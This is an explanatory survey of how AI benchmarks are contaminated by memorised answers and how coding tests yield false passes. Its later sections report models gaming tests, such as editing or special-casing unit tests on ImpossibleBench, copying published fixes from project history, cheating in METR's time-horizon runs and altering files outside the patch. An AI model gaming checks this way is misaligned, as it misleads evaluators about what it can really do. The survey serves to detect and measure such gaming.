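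A model's average score can stay steady even when its results on individual problems change. On MATH-500, several Qwen models kept nearly the same score because the number of problems they stopped getting right roughly matched the number they started getting right. Models from the same family also tended to fail on the same reversed problems. Models from different families overlapped less, which suggests that difficulty alone didn't determine which problems they failed.

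Zhao and colleagues also report that some models gave the original answer to the reversed problem, which they describe as memorisation-like. But the reversed problem includes the original answer in its text, so a model that answers 25 to the reversed bike problem may remember the original or may just have copied the number from the question. Changing the numbers without reversing the problem avoids this ambiguity, because the old answer then does not appear in the question.

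*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested the leading commercial models of early 2026 on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, rewritten in 13 unusual formats that keep the right answers the same. Some formats distort the sentences or encode the text visually. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 52%. A model could do well by decoding the text and recalling a published answer, so GPT-5.4's small drop doesn't rule out memorisation. Claude Opus 4.6's large drop shows only that the formats hindered it.

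### A baseline from new questions

Some models change their answers whenever the wording changes, and a tester could mistake this for responding to a change in the correct answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) guards against this mistake by making two versions of each problem. The first changes a single number, which should change the answer, and the second only rewords the problem, which should not. A model that solves the problem passes both, one that repeats a stored answer fails the first, and an unstable one tends to fail both.

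To control for difficulty, the tester can compare the altered questions with new ones of the same kind, or use edits that leave the solution method unchanged, as Huang and colleagues did. To control for ambiguity, the tester can ask people who haven't seen the originals to answer the altered questions, then drop any question on which they disagree.

The hardest objection is that a model may give the old answer because the altered question still contains the cues that made it attractive, and those cues would work even on a question the model had never seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, separated the effects of cues and memorisation in a test where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When they deleted every noun from MNLI, a set of such items, models that answered directly still kept 36–72% of their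 above-chance performance. MNLI is widely circulated, so memorisation could explain this result.

They then wrote 368 new items, using text from after 1 September 2026, and had volunteers check the answers. Some items imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its known cues, such as a "not" in the contradictions. With the nouns removed, all eight language models they tested kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style than on the others. None of the models can have seen the new items, so cues in the writing must account for the difference. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead removed the small words that carry such cues, the models kept more of their performance on the other items.

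To make the same comparison in the worked example, the tester writes 200 new questions, alters them in the same way, and gives the model the altered versions. Suppose the model again misses 80, and in 45 of those misses it picks the original question's answer. That is 18 more than the 27 expected if the misses were spread evenly across the wrong options, and memory can't explain the excess because the original questions were never published. On the published questions, 60 misses repeated the old answer, so about 15 of them would point to memory. Tempting options, shared defaults and ordinary mistakes would produce the other 45 anyway.

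## Testing for memorised answers

When a model keeps producing the same output, users of self-consistency take this as a sign that the answer is right. In 2024, Dong and colleagues proposed taking it instead as a sign that the model has memorised the item, and built a detector on that idea called Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD). Both interpretations can be true of the same item, since memorised answers are often correct. The majority vote used in self-consistency compares only the final answers, whereas CDD compares the texts that lead to them.

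### How CDD measures repetition

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. The model answers the question once with greedy decoding and 50 times at temperature 0.8.
2. A program cuts every reply to its first 100 tokens. It then counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each sample into the greedy reply. This count is the edit distance.
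3. A sample is close if its edit distance is at most 5% of the length of the longest reply, which allows five edits in 100 tokens. The peakedness is the share of the 50 samples that are close.
4. If the peakedness exceeds a threshold, CDD classes the question as contaminated.

Dong and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01, so a single close sample out of 50 (0.02) is enough to exceed it. CDD therefore assumes that a model which hasn't memorised an item will almost never write nearly the same hundred tokens twice.

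In one GSM8K problem, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more, which leaves her with 29. Suppose all 50 samples end in 29, but the working is worded differently in each. The agreement rate is 1 and the peakedness is 0. If all 50 samples instead repeat the same sentences but half end in 28, the agreement rate falls to 0.5, while the peakedness rises to 1 because the texts differ by only one token.

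CDD also depends on the length of the replies. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and CDD then compares only the openings, not the answers. If each reply is one letter, 5% of its length is less than one edit, so only identical replies count as close. The peakedness is then the share of samples that match the greedy letter, which equals the agreement rate when that letter is also the most common answer. On a test with one-letter replies, the same number would count as evidence of a right answer under one method and of contamination under CDD, which would flag almost every question.

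### Contamination that leaves the wording varied

Sela tested CDD on three small Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, after deliberately training them on test questions. The training data contained one, five or ten copies of each leaked question. Sela also varied how much of the model the training could change. One method, LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights. Sela then used CDD to distinguish the leaked questions from unseen ones, where guessing is right half the time.

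The table shows the accuracy for the largest model on GSM8K after three passes through the training data. The last column is for a rival method based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model and tends to be lower for text the model has trained on.

| Weights that training could change | Copies of each question | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, about 0.2% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
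| LoRA, about 0.2% | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| LoRA, about 6% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| LoRA, about 6% | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| LoRA, about 6% | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| All of them | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All of them | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| All of them | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With five copies and full training, the model had been trained on each leaked question fifteen times. Perplexity identified every one, but CDD still did no better than chance. CDD's accuracy jumped only when training had collapsed the output, so that the model wrote the same text almost regardless of sampling. Before that point, the model had learned from the leaked questions, but its answers to them still varied. On MATH, even with ten copies and full training, CDD scored 0.51 and perplexity scored 0.98. If anything, these results overstate CDD's accuracy, because Sela chose the threshold that worked best on the evaluation questions.

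CDD is still easier to apply than perplexity because it needs only sampled text. Perplexity needs the probability of every token in the question, which a commercial service may not reveal. The models were also tiny by current standards. Dong and colleagues reported good results on models with 7 billion parameters, and larger models generally memorise more.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, tested a similar detector, which also compares samples with the greedy reply, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It flagged 60–78% of the contaminated problems and 18–33% of the clean ones. A flag multiplies the odds of contamination by 2.3 to 3.7, depending on the model. If 5% of a test's problems had leaked, a flagged problem would have only an 11–16% chance of having leaked.

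Even those figures may overstate how well the detector works. The contaminated problems came from MATH-500 and older AIME papers, and He and colleagues kept the ones whose text the model could complete exactly. The clean problems came from other sets, including AIME 2025. If the clean problems were harder, the models' answers to them would have varied more anyway, and the detector would have picked up difficulty as well as memorisation.

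In a second experiment, He and colleagues avoided this difficulty by following the same problems before and after training. Their detector, LogitTrace, measures how early the model's layers settle on the digits of an answer, since they settle earlier on contaminated problems. Before this training, it flagged 2.2% of the chosen problems. After heavy training on them, the model could complete 78.5% of the texts exactly, and LogitTrace flagged 45.1%. The rise shows that the signal responds to exposure, but the detector still missed more than half the problems the model had trained on.

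### The same answer with different working

When agreement is high and peakedness is low, the model reaches 29 every time but explains it differently each time, much as a person who understood the problem would. This shows that the model did not recite one stored solution, but it may still have stored the number 29 and written new working around it in each sample.

Models can write several different lines of reasoning for an answer fixed in advance. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gives a model a mathematics problem and a student's wrong answer, and has it write different lines of reasoning that could have led to that answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews two earlier findings that support this. Turpin and colleagues changed models' answers by hinting at a wrong option or reordering the options, and the models' written explanations didn't mention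 the hints or the reordering. Lanham and colleagues found that models often had their answer before they wrote any reasoning.

A model can also give similar working for opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where the same model answered a question one way under one condition and the opposite way under another. The two explanations were 96% as similar as explanations that led to matching answers. In one pair, both explanations contained the same three facts, about a Japanese astronomer, a comet and a guitar teacher, but reached opposite conclusions. If the same working can precede either answer, it can't have determined which one the model gave. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

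Variation in reasoning is also too common to be strong evidence, by itself, for or against memorisation. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared models' reasoning in different languages and found that the steps and their order differed in all 21 language pairs, even where the final answers agreed. The same was true of two pieces of reasoning in English.

A tester should at least check whether the different workings are compatible. In the problem about Henry's 60-mile bike trip, the two sound solutions that reach 25 are both consistent with a second stop at mile 45. Another sample might wrongly place the second stop 15 miles after the first, at mile 35, and then count the 25 miles left to the end. The answer is the same, but the location of the stop contradicts the sound solutions, and the 25 miles are the wrong stretch of road.

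Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose a way to automate this check in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*. Their method takes the samples that share the most common answer, splits the reasoning in each into separate claims, and uses another model to judge whether the claims in one sample imply those in the next. They argue that samples can agree strongly on an answer while giving contradictory explanations, but they have published only the plan for their main study, without results.

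Their formula also seems unable to separate the cases above. It treats two claims as far apart if neither implies the other, which is true of compatible steps from different methods as well as contradictory steps. A model that could solve the problem in two good ways would therefore score badly for stability.

In a more useful part of the same proposal, the tester changes one step of the working and checks whether the answer changes with it. If "half of 18 is 9" becomes "half of 18 is 8", Martha should end up with 28 crayons. If the model continues from the altered working and still gives 29, the answer may not have depended on that step. The model may also have corrected the mistake, which *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* counts as a separate outcome for this reason. Reading the continuation would usually show whether the model corrected the step openly. If it didn't and still gave 29, a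 stored answer becomes more plausible.

### Withholding what a solver needs

A more direct test is to remove information needed to solve the problem and ask for the answer anyway. For example, the tester could leave the length of the trip out of Henry's problem. Nobody could then work out the distance between the stops, so if a model still answers 25 in 48 of 50 samples, the problem was almost certainly in its training data.

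Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Reveree*, using capture-the-flag challenges. These are security puzzles in which solvers normally take apart a program file to find a secret string, called the flag. The researchers gave the models only the written description of each challenge. The table compares the models' scores on picoCTF, a public set of fairly easy challenges, with their normal scores when they had the files.

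| Model | Exact flag without the files | At least four characters in a row right | Solved with the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.4% | 25.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 25.9% | 88.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 0% | 18.5% | 81.5% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 27 challenges, which would mean Opus 4.7 reproduced two flags. This is good evidence that it had memorised those two, because a complete flag is very hard to guess. The partial matches are weaker evidence, since flags often contain readable words that a model could guess from the description. On a harder set, NYU-CTF, no model produced an exact flag, and partial matches were at most 3.3%.

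Reciting flags from the description can't account for much of Opus 4.7's 92.6%. But the test gives only a minimum for memorisation. A model that can't recite the flag may still have memorised the method from a published walkthrough. It may also recall nothing until it is shown part of the program, which the test withholds.

Benkraouda and colleagues also renamed the challenges, but only those that a model had already solved. The new names shouldn't matter to a solver. On NYU-CTF, Opus 4.7 then solved 92% of the renamed challenges, Codex 81% and GPT-5 70%. On picoCTF, where the models had recalled parts of flags, all three still solved at least 95%. If memorised flags explained the drop, it should have been larger on picoCTF. One possible reason for the drop on NYU-CTF is that a model can solve a hard challenge once and fail the next time even if nothing changes. Running the original challenges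 a second time would show how much of the drop comes from the new names.

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reproduce the numerical results of 20 astrophysics papers, given the data and the text of each paper with the results masked. To check for memorisation, Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and made the models guess. Seven models from 2025 got between 1.8% and 8.3% of the answers right.

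Ye and colleagues consider this low enough not to worry about, though they caution that it isn't a strict upper bound. It varies by model. OpenAI's o3 scored about 8% without code and 16% with it, so guesses could in principle account for up to half its score. For GPT-5, the figures were about 2% and 18%. Some of the right guesses may not have come from memory. An astronomer could roughly estimate the typical masses of merging black holes without analysing the data, though nobody would guess that 864,268 stars meet a certain set of conditions.

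Answers can also leak through the test itself. When Ye and colleagues left the results unmasked, some models scored 15 to 20 points higher by copying them, often after failing to compute them. Repeated samples would then agree on the right number, and searching the training data would not explain the agreement.

To separate memory from guessing, the tester needs to know how often a guess succeeds. The tester could measure this by running the same test on material that appeared after the model's training. If models without code got 5% of the results right for old papers and 4% for new ones, guessing would account for most of the 5%.

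### Planting test questions on purpose

Outsiders rarely know what was in a commercial model's training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty by training pairs of models from scratch. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text, but one also received planted material, including questions and answers from several benchmarks. Each question was planted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. The planted material made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

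For some benchmarks, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on the planted questions. Accuracy on unplanted questions from the same benchmarks rose only slightly, and for some benchmarks it fell.

The clearest case is WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences in which one small change reverses the answer. In a pair of this style, the missing word in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big" is "trophy", but if "big" is changed to "small", it is "suitcase". Wei and colleagues planted only one sentence from each pair. The models did worse on the partners of planted sentences than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. Memorising an answer therefore made the models more likely to give it when the other answer was right, which is what testers expect when they alter a question on purpose.

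Memorised answers also depended on format. When questions were planted in the training data as multiple choice but tested as sentences with a gap, planting more copies lowered accuracy. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions couldn't answer the originals. Models trained on paraphrased biographies, however, could still recall facts about the person when asked in a new way.

Training on a question does not guarantee that the model remembers it. The same number of copies had less effect in a larger body of training text, and models forgot material inserted only in the first quarter of training. Finding a question in the training data therefore shows only that the model had an opportunity to memorise it.

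The Hubble models have at most 8 billion parameters and weren't trained further to become assistants, so larger reasoning models may carry more over from one question to another. Hubble still has an advantage over most other studies of contamination. Its planted questions were chosen at random, so difficulty can't explain a performance gap between them and the unplanted ones.

### Estimating how much leaked questions inflate a score

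Some of the same researchers then asked whether developers could use planting to correct a score. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), the developer adds some test questions to the training data at known rates. Knowing which questions were added, the developer can use them to learn what memorisation looks like in that model.

The simplest correction is to drop the questions that the model has probably memorised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 questions have leaked. The model answers all 30 correctly, and 42 of the other 70, for a score of 72%. Dropping the leaked questions gives 42 out of 70, or 60%. That is accurate if the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest. But if they were unusually hard, and the model would have solved only 6 of them unaided, its score without the leak would have been 48%.

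A better correction also estimates whether the model would have answered a question correctly without the leak. For each question, let c be the estimated probability that it leaked, g the estimated probability of a correct answer without a leak, and y the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The corrected score is

the average over all questions of c × g + (1 − c) × y.

The formula keeps the actual result for a question that clearly didn't leak, where c is 0, and replaces it with the estimate g for one that clearly did. In the example, the formula would give 48% if g were accurate. Wei and colleagues estimated c from the probabilities that the model assigned to the question's text, and g from how a different model did on the question.

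They tried this on simulated MMLU tests of 500 questions each, with 30% of the questions leaked. The true score was that of the Hubble model trained without planted test questions. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

| Which questions leaked | No correction | Dropping leaked questions | Combined formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random ones, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
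| Random ones, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

When leaks are heavy and random, the combined formula reduces the error in the score from 13 points to less than 2. When the leaked questions are easy, the formula makes the score less accurate, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway and the score needed almost no correction. When they are hard, it leaves an error of 15 points. A developer who doesn't know which kind of question leaked therefore can't be sure that the corrected score is better than the original.

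Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate the estimate of c, and planting Wikipedia passages worked about as well as planting test questions. Estimating g took several hundred planted questions. However, only a developer can use this method, and the simulation covers only exact copies, while real leaks also include paraphrases and near-duplicates.

The correction applies to a whole score and is less informative about single answers. When a leaked question had one copy in the training data, the best estimate of c ranked it above a clean question only 56% of the time. With 64 or more copies, it did so every time. A tester could therefore identify an individual answer that was heavily memorised, but rarely one that appeared in the training data only once.

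### Newly written questions

Testers outside the company can write new questions instead. The best-known example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of school mathematics problems written to resemble GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored noticeably lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models showed little difference.

Comparing scores on old and new questions can mislead if the two sets differ in difficulty, a problem Benkraouda and colleagues note with security challenges. Suppose a model scores 85% on the old questions and 75% on the new ones. It may have memorised some of the old answers, or the new questions may be harder. One way to check is to test a model that finished training before either set existed. If it scores 60% and 52%, difficulty probably explains most of the 10-point gap. Testing people who have seen neither set can also work.

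The best design avoids the matching problem by imitating Hubble. Benchmark developers write all the questions at once, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Any later gap in a model's scores between the halves that is too big for chance must come from publication. The split has to be planned before release, so this design doesn't work for a benchmark that is already fully public.

The planted MMLU questions suggest how big a gap to expect. In the heaviest random case, leaking 30% of the questions raised the overall score by 13.1 points, so accuracy on the leaked questions must have risen by about 44 points. The rise was about 21 points with 16 copies and at most 6 with one copy. Detecting a slight leak therefore takes many questions. With 200 old and 200 new questions and scores around 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of 8 points in either direction. With 2,000 of each, the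 margin is about 2.5 points. A full year of AIME has only 30 problems, so comparing one year with the next leaves a margin of about 20 points, and only a massive leak would show up. Sampling each problem fifty times would barely help, because the uncertainty comes mainly from which problems are in each set.

New questions also have to differ in substance from old ones. Hubble's planted sets included ELLie, a test in which models fill in what a sentence leaves unsaid. Models without planted material scored close to zero, while those with it scored above 50% even on questions supposedly left out of their training data. Many ELLie questions share their first sentence with others, so the models had in effect already seen part of the "unseen" ones. A question that reuses an old passage or the plot of an old problem may have the same flaw.

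If the questions are new, a high score rules out recall of the answer key, because no key existed when the model trained. It doesn't rule out shortcuts or shared defaults. For example, if the answer to a new question about trees happens to be "oak", nearly every model would get it right by default. Test writers who copy an old test's format to match its difficulty may also copy cues in its wording that give answers away. Testers have to check for these cues separately, for instance by hiding part of each new question and seeing whether the models still agree on the answer.

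## Finding passes that do not solve the task in coding tests

Coding benchmarks rarely have a single right answer, because many different programs can do the same job. They use unit tests, which run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the results against expected ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this process in SWE-bench, a set of tasks from twelve open-source projects. The model gets a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch must pass all the tests, which the model can't see. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the project still works.

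In a coding test, convergence means that many runs pass. If 48 of 50 runs pass, they may have produced 48 different programs. Some may be correct. Others may repeat the project's own fix, from memory or from a copy online, or may fit the tests without doing what the description asks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, where the test results don't show whether the model did what was asked. In one, the model has to add a cache, but the tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong. Functions that store and return nothing therefore pass, so fifty runs could all pass without producing a working cache. In the other, a program lists installed applications and uses the folder name when it can't read an application's name. Two systems followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test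 expected "Sample" because the project's own fix removes the ".app" ending. That step wasn't in the instructions, so fifty careful runs could all fail.

### Tests that contradict the description

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains tasks that a model can pass only by violating the written description. In one, a function has to count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18, but a "one-off" change to the test makes it expect three. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the tests contradict each other as well as the description.

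Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes, which Zhong and colleagues applied to 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench screened by engineers, and to 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench. To check the SWE-bench changes, they ran each altered test on the project's own fix and on an empty patch, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of the two passed. They did not check the LiveCodeBench changes this way because those problems have no standard solutions.

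A test file that doesn't run gets through this check because it fails with every patch. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered file was broken. Such tasks can make the count of violations too low, since a model that would have violated the description may be unable to pass. They can also make it too high, since a model that only repairs the file may count as a violator.

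The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, compared with 2.9% (three of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Models passed mainly by changing the tests or by writing code that behaved differently when tested. Task size may not explain the whole gap, because the models also had more tools on SWE-bench.

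The setup made a large difference to these rates, as the conflicting tasks show.

| Change to the setup | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Permission to stop and flag the task | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
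| Permission to stop and flag the task | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Permission to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero on SWE-bench, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and preserved more of the genuine passes, though models could still write code that handled the tests as special cases.

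In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) altered SWE-bench tests in the same style and report that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on 81% of the tasks. The difference from GPT-5's 76% doesn't show a trend, because their changes to the tests weren't the same as those used for GPT-5.

These percentages measure how often a model violates the description when it can't pass otherwise, not what share of its ordinary passes are false. Suppose a model can properly solve 80 of 100 ordinary tasks. On those 80, a correct program passes, so the model doesn't need to violate the description. On the other 20, it usually can't see the tests it would have to fit. Its passes might all be sound even if it violates the description on 76% of impossible tasks. Another model might never violate the description on impossible tasks and still pass an ordinary task with a cache that doesn't work, because it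 made a mistake that the tests didn't catch.

### False passes on ordinary tasks

To measure how often ordinary passes are false, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models read the logs of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. A run counted as a violation only if the log showed that the model had knowingly used illegitimate means that affected its grade or were meant to. The table shows the results for SWE-Bench Pro. The comparison for each company includes only tasks that all the compared models passed, and a task was counted if any passing run on it was a violation.

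| Model | Tasks with a violation | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

Most of the violations involved finding the real fix in the project's stored history. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to that history or to the internet, and they do not attribute the recent low rates to better behaviour. The rates also depend on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of tasks.

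A model that copied a fix may have been able to write one without copying. Dan and colleagues examined a leading model's passes on SWE-Bench Pro and found that it had copied the published solution on 351 tasks. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks. About a third of the copied passes therefore depended on copying, or at least were not repeated on a second attempt. The 237 could still include fixes that the model remembered from training, which blocking access does not prevent.

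### How to score a run that cheated

After finding the runs in which a model cheated, a tester can score them in three simple ways. Suppose that in 100 runs the model passes honestly in 60, cheats in 20 and fails in 20. Its score is 60% if the tester counts the cheating runs as failures, 75% if the tester drops them, and 80% if the tester counts them as successes.

The choice can matter far more than that. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software.

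| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Each depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that it would always have failed, and counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded. Dropping them assumes that the remaining runs are representative, but doing so left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The highest estimate is also well beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

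The 237 passes that survived Dan and colleagues' check suggest that the truth usually lies between the two extremes. But that result comes from a different benchmark, so METR can't use it to determine where in the range GPT-5.6 Sol belongs. Closing the loophole and rerunning the same tasks would be a direct way to find out.

OpenAI had a legal right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

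### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of those audited. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test loads a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

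The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. It can't be applied to the other 362 problems, which OpenAI didn't audit. Because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, the audit was much more likely to find tests that reject good programs than tests that accept bad ones.

The same audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an option called "edit_only" that the description doesn't specify. While working on the problem, the model wrote that the project had added such an option around version 4.1. An unfair test can expose a remembered solution in the same way as a wrong answer key, because passing it requires information missing from the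 task. This evidence is weaker if the model could have guessed the option's name from the surrounding code.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. By then, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Based on the first review, tests that check too little could account for about 30 of those passes. The others would have required a good guess or knowledge of the fix, unless the reviewers mislabeled some sound tasks as broken.

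Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Grouping the tasks by main defect shows whether the tests more often passed wrong solutions or failed correct ones.

| Main defect | Tasks | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 | Correct programs fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct programs fail |
| Fault in the grading program or its environment | 247 | Correct programs fail |
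| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Incomplete programs pass |
| Other | 21 | |

By this count, 403 tasks had defects that could lower a score and 56 had defects that could raise it. After Dan and colleagues added the missing detail about the ".app" ending to the instructions, all five systems they tested solved that task, which none had solved before.

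The count probably understates the errors that favour models, because one of the two main audits examined failed runs, and weak tests let wrong solutions pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for weak tests by adding stricter ones to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, and GPT-5.2's, at its high reasoning setting, fell from 71.8% to 56.8%. More than a fifth of each model's passes therefore failed the stricter tests. Some of those passes may still have been correct, since new tests can also require details that the task description leaves open.

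### Adding hidden tests

To find programs fitted to the tests, a tester can write more tests, hide them from the model, and run them on the patches that passed. For the cache task, one new test could store a value and try to read it back. If 48 of 50 patches passed the original tests but only 20 of those pass the new one, at least 28 patches passed without solving the task, provided the new test is fair.

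A new test needs to be checked against the project's own fix, but that isn't enough, because the fix also passes the unfair "get_annotation" test. A better check is to have an engineer who hasn't seen the tests or the fix write a program from the description. If that program fails, either the engineer made a mistake or the test checks for something the description doesn't say. Dan and colleagues used this method to check their repaired instructions.

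The tester should also apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading it. In a few of Dan and colleagues' runs, the model had altered files outside its patch, and those runs passed in the model's workspace but failed in a clean one.

Hidden tests don't identify copied or remembered fixes, which usually pass because they are correct. Blocking access to the internet and the project's history prevents copying, but the tester has to run the model again to check that the block works. One of Luo and colleagues' repairs closed the old route to the protected material but left a readable copy elsewhere, which the model found in one of seven new runs. For remembered fixes, testers need the methods described in the section on memorised answers, such as newly written tasks.

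### Comparing the tests with the description

The tester can also list everything the description requires and everything the tests check, then compare the lists. Incomplete programs can pass if a requirement has no test. If a test checks something the description doesn't require, correct programs can fail it, and a model that passes it may have already known the fix.

Biyani and Dvijotham automated the search for outright contradictions. One language model agent translates the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, a second translates the tests, and a third connects the two. A proof checker then confirms any contradiction between the translations. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, the system wrongly cleared 8.1% of the altered tasks and left 34.9% undecided. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the code and tests and gave a verdict directly, it wrongly cleared 39.8%.

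However, the proof-based system raised more false alarms than the simple reading, flagging 6.0% of unaltered tasks compared with 2.3%. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks contain a contradiction. At these rates, the proof-based system would flag about 29 of the contradictory tasks and 57 sound ones, while the simple reading would flag about 30 and 22. Some of the false alarms may be real faults, given what OpenAI found in SWE-bench. In either case, a person has to read the flagged tasks.

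### Reading a random sample of passes

Neither check shows how a model reached its pass. To find out, someone has to read the task description, the patch and the log of what the model did, and look for signs that it changed the tests, wrote code that handles only the test cases, searched for the published fix or ignored some of the requirements.

The tester should draw the passes at random, and from different tasks if the aim is to judge a whole benchmark. Fifty passes on one task may all share the same fault. If x of n passes turn out to be false, let p = x/n. The 95% Wilson interval, which works well for small shares, then runs between

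(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| False passes found | Interval from 50 readings | Interval from 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 20% | 11.2% to 33.0% | 13.3% to 28.9% |

Fifty clean readings are therefore enough to rule out rates like those Luo and colleagues found for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro. They are too few to show that false passes are rarer than one in twenty, but a hundred would be enough.

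The intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the reader judges every pass correctly. In Luo and colleagues' paper, two authors independently judged 39 runs and disagreed on five about whether the pass was legitimate, and the same person was stricter each time. At that rate, two readers would disagree on about six of fifty passes, which matters as much as the sampling error. Having two people read every pass and settle their disagreements against a written standard reduces this problem.

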